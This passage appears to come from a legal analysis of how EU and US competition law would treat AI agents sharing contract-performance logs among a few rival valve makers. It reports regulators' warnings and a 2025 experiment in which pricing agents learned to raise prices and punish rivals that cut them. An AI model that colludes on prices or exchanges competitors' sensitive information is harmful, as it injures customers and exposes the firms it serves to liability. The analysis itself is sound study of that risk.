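The two agencies' joint 2014 statement on cybersecurity offers a partial model. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies thought that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, such as the signatures that identify an attack, and not prices, output, customers, costs or plans. A performance-only record also leaves out most of those. But an attack signature describes an attacker, and the Spanish register described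 borrowers, so neither is a precedent for giving a firm information about its competitor.

Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts considered claims that pricing software had helped firms fix prices. In both cases, the law firm says, the outcome depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A claim could proceed if it did, but not if it used each client's data separately.

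If Alder's pricing agent read a private log of Birch's and Cedar's breaches, a court might consider the log a similar pool. If the log were public, the information would no longer be "non-public", but the agent could still use it to decide when to raise prices. The rulings concerned pricing software, so it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a record of deliveries.

In September 2026, the Justice Department also settled a case with Agri Stats over benchmarking among competitors. Katerberg and Ortega Alvarez (2026), in *DOJ-Agri Stats Settlement Offers Key Benchmarking Lessons*, see the settlement as new guidance on how competitors may compare their performance. A registry that wanted more certainty could ask the department for a business review, through which firms can seek its view of a planned collaboration.

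### Warnings about AI agents in 2026

Competition authorities have begun to examine AI agents, mostly without proposing new competition rules. The French authority's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) studies the whole sector, in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. Agents that complete purchases for consumers were not yet available in France when the authority published the opinion.

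The Autorité de la concurrence reports in its summary, *AI agents*, that companies and institutions it consulted warned that algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs coordinate with each other, could occur in agent commerce if agents began to take part in price negotiations. The valve makers' agents in the example already negotiate prices, so the warning would apply to their market even if the log contained no prices.

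The Autorité de la concurrence wants public bodies to apply existing law fully and to try non-binding guidance before new rules. It also recommends that nobody with a dominant position control the technical standards for agent commerce. That recommendation could also apply to a performance registry. If one large agent developer decided what counted as a breach or which certifiers to accept, it could favour sellers that used its own agents.

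Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published a discussion paper on agents. According to an article in the National Law Review, the paper warns that agents might collude or exchange information even if the people behind them have not explicitly agreed to do so. The ban on cartels still applies to firms that use algorithms. The article advises companies to check what their agents share with others, especially about prices, stocks and capacity, and to consider requiring legal approval before an agent deals with a competitor's system.

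The CMA is also interested in the intermediaries that collect such data. In February 2026 it began investigating suspected information sharing among large hotel chains through a common data provider, according to Mayer Brown. The investigation had not established that the hotels broke the law, but it is relevant to a contract registry, which would also be a common data provider.

Singapore's competition commission published its first market study of AI in November. Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026) reports the commission's concern that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices. The commission also warned that AI tools could produce fake reviews on a larger scale, and that dominant suppliers might stop competing agents from working with other operating systems. Both warnings matter for a performance log, because fake entries can mislead buyers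 and an agent that can't connect to the registry can't build a record.

Existing law doesn't cover every way agents might keep prices high. *Agentic AI*, from the Belgian legal site Lexgo, explains that firms don't break the law merely by behaving in parallel, but that such behaviour is hard to distinguish from illegal signalling. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which AI agents in a repeated pricing game learned to charge more and to punish rivals that cut prices. If Alder's and Cedar's agents each noticed Birch's breaches in a public log and raised prices independently, an authority might be unable to prove any infringement. It could still challenge the log, since Article 101 covers information exchanges that make such an outcome more likely.

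### Liability for an agent's disclosures

Under EU competition law, a firm can't avoid responsibility for an illegal pricing practice by blaming its software. The European Commission compares an algorithm to an employee or an outside consultant under the firm's direction or control. If Birch's agent tells Alder's agent what Birch will charge next month, Birch can be liable even if nobody at the company told the agent to do so. The same reasoning should apply when an agent discloses capacity or plans, although the Commission states the rule for prices.

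Alder could be liable too. If a firm receives sensitive information from a competitor and stays in the market, authorities may presume that it uses it. The firm can avoid this by reporting the disclosure to the authorities or by publicly distancing itself, for example by replying clearly that it doesn't want such information. Alder could program its agent to send that reply automatically, alert a lawyer and keep the message away from the part of the system that sets prices. But these precautions would not be convincing if the agent kept collecting the same data from a registry every few minutes.

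An email sent to employees' personal addresses does not alone prove that a company knew its contents. With other evidence, authorities may presume that the recipients read it, but they can try to show that they never received it, didn't look at the relevant part or opened it only later. A company might find this harder to show for an agent, which often processes a message within seconds and logs that it did.

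A registry is a third party, like a trustee, so Birch's liability depends partly on whether it could have foreseen that the registry would pass sensitive information to Alder. If Birch joined a registry whose rules let rivals read every entry, it would probably have accepted that risk. The registry's operator could also be liable if it knowingly helped a cartel, as AC-Treuhand did.

Birch's legal position is better if Dunmore posts a review without asking Birch. Dunmore is allowed to independently show Birch's quote to Alder, so Dunmore should also be able to report a late delivery. On an open system such as ERC-8004, Birch couldn't prevent the review and might never have agreed to share anything. That protects Birch from blame, but the information is just as useful to Alder.

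American enforcers give similar advice. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, told companies to know which data enter their pricing tools and where the results go. He also urged any company that finds possible misconduct to contact the department before finishing its own investigation, so it can reserve its place in the queue for leniency.

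### Four logs compared

The table applies these rules to four versions of the log. It assumes that the entries contain no prices, quantities or plans.

| Log | Probable legal position | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments, recorded for sellers | Lawful if there are many sellers, entries hide which seller reported, and access is equal | Settled in principle for EU credit registers; an inference for other trades |
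| Sellers' deliveries, recorded for buyers only | Probably lawful if buyers have equal access and decide separately what to do | Inference |
| Sellers' deliveries, visible to their rivals | Depends on the effects; hard to defend with few sellers | Inference |
| Commitments between rivals | Unlawful if it helps to run a cartel | Settled for cartels; an inference for lawful agreements |

A log that records customers for sellers is closest to the Spanish register, but the valve makers could not safely copy that register. With only three of them, the market is highly concentrated. Hiding the seller's name would not work well either. If an entry recorded that Dunmore had failed to pay, and Dunmore had never bought from Alder, Alder would know that the seller was Birch or Cedar. In a market with 50 sellers, the same entry would leave 49 possibilities. The Spanish register included outstanding balances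 and collateral, which suggests that a record of customers may cover more than performance.

**Sellers recorded for buyers.** More than 50 chemical companies already share assessments and audits of their suppliers through Together for Sustainability, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*. These cover environmental and social standards rather than late deliveries, and the scheme's existence doesn't prove that it is lawful. The main danger is that buyers also collude on price. The same article reports that in 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating their negotiations to push down the purchase price.

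The builders should therefore not use the registry to discuss what they pay. They should also not agree to stop buying from sellers that score below 90%. The Court relied on independent decisions when it refused to infer a boycott from the existence of a register, and an agreed cutoff would replace those decisions. The International Cotton Association's rule against new contracts with listed firms also goes further than information sharing, because it too replaces independent decisions. The rule might be defensible as a way to enforce arbitration awards, but *Asnef-Equifax* doesn't settle that question.

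In the United States, a bare agreement among buyers to fix purchase prices is illegal regardless of its effects. According to the article, courts should weigh the benefits of an agreement against its harm when it supports a genuine collaboration. A delivery record with no prices would have a good claim to that treatment.

If rivals could read sellers' entries, an authority would probably have to examine the effects on competition, because the Commission does not list exchanges of past outcomes among restrictions by object. The authority could find several grounds for objection, since three valve makers cover the whole market, the entries name them and the data are recent. The registry would then have to prove that letting rivals read the entries was indispensable.

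The same log might be lawful for 500 small translation agents. The Commission considers information exchanges unlikely to restrict competition in very fragmented markets. It also says an exchange can have harmful effects only if the participants cover a large enough share of the market. A registry that serves many trades would therefore need different access rules for each, and would have to review them if mergers left a market with only a few sellers.

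A quota agreed between rivals, or a promise to stay away from each other's customers, is illegal whether or not anyone records it. If competitors exchange information to check that members of a cartel have complied, the Commission assesses the exchange as part of the cartel. Leaving the price and the quota out of the record would not change this.

Rivals can also make lawful commitments to each other, such as a joint research project or Cedar's sale of 50 valves to Alder to cover a shortage. They may exchange the information they need to carry out such an agreement, so Alder can keep its own record of whether Cedar delivered. The sale does not require sharing the outcome with Birch, so the registry would need a separate reason to publish it in a log that Birch can read.
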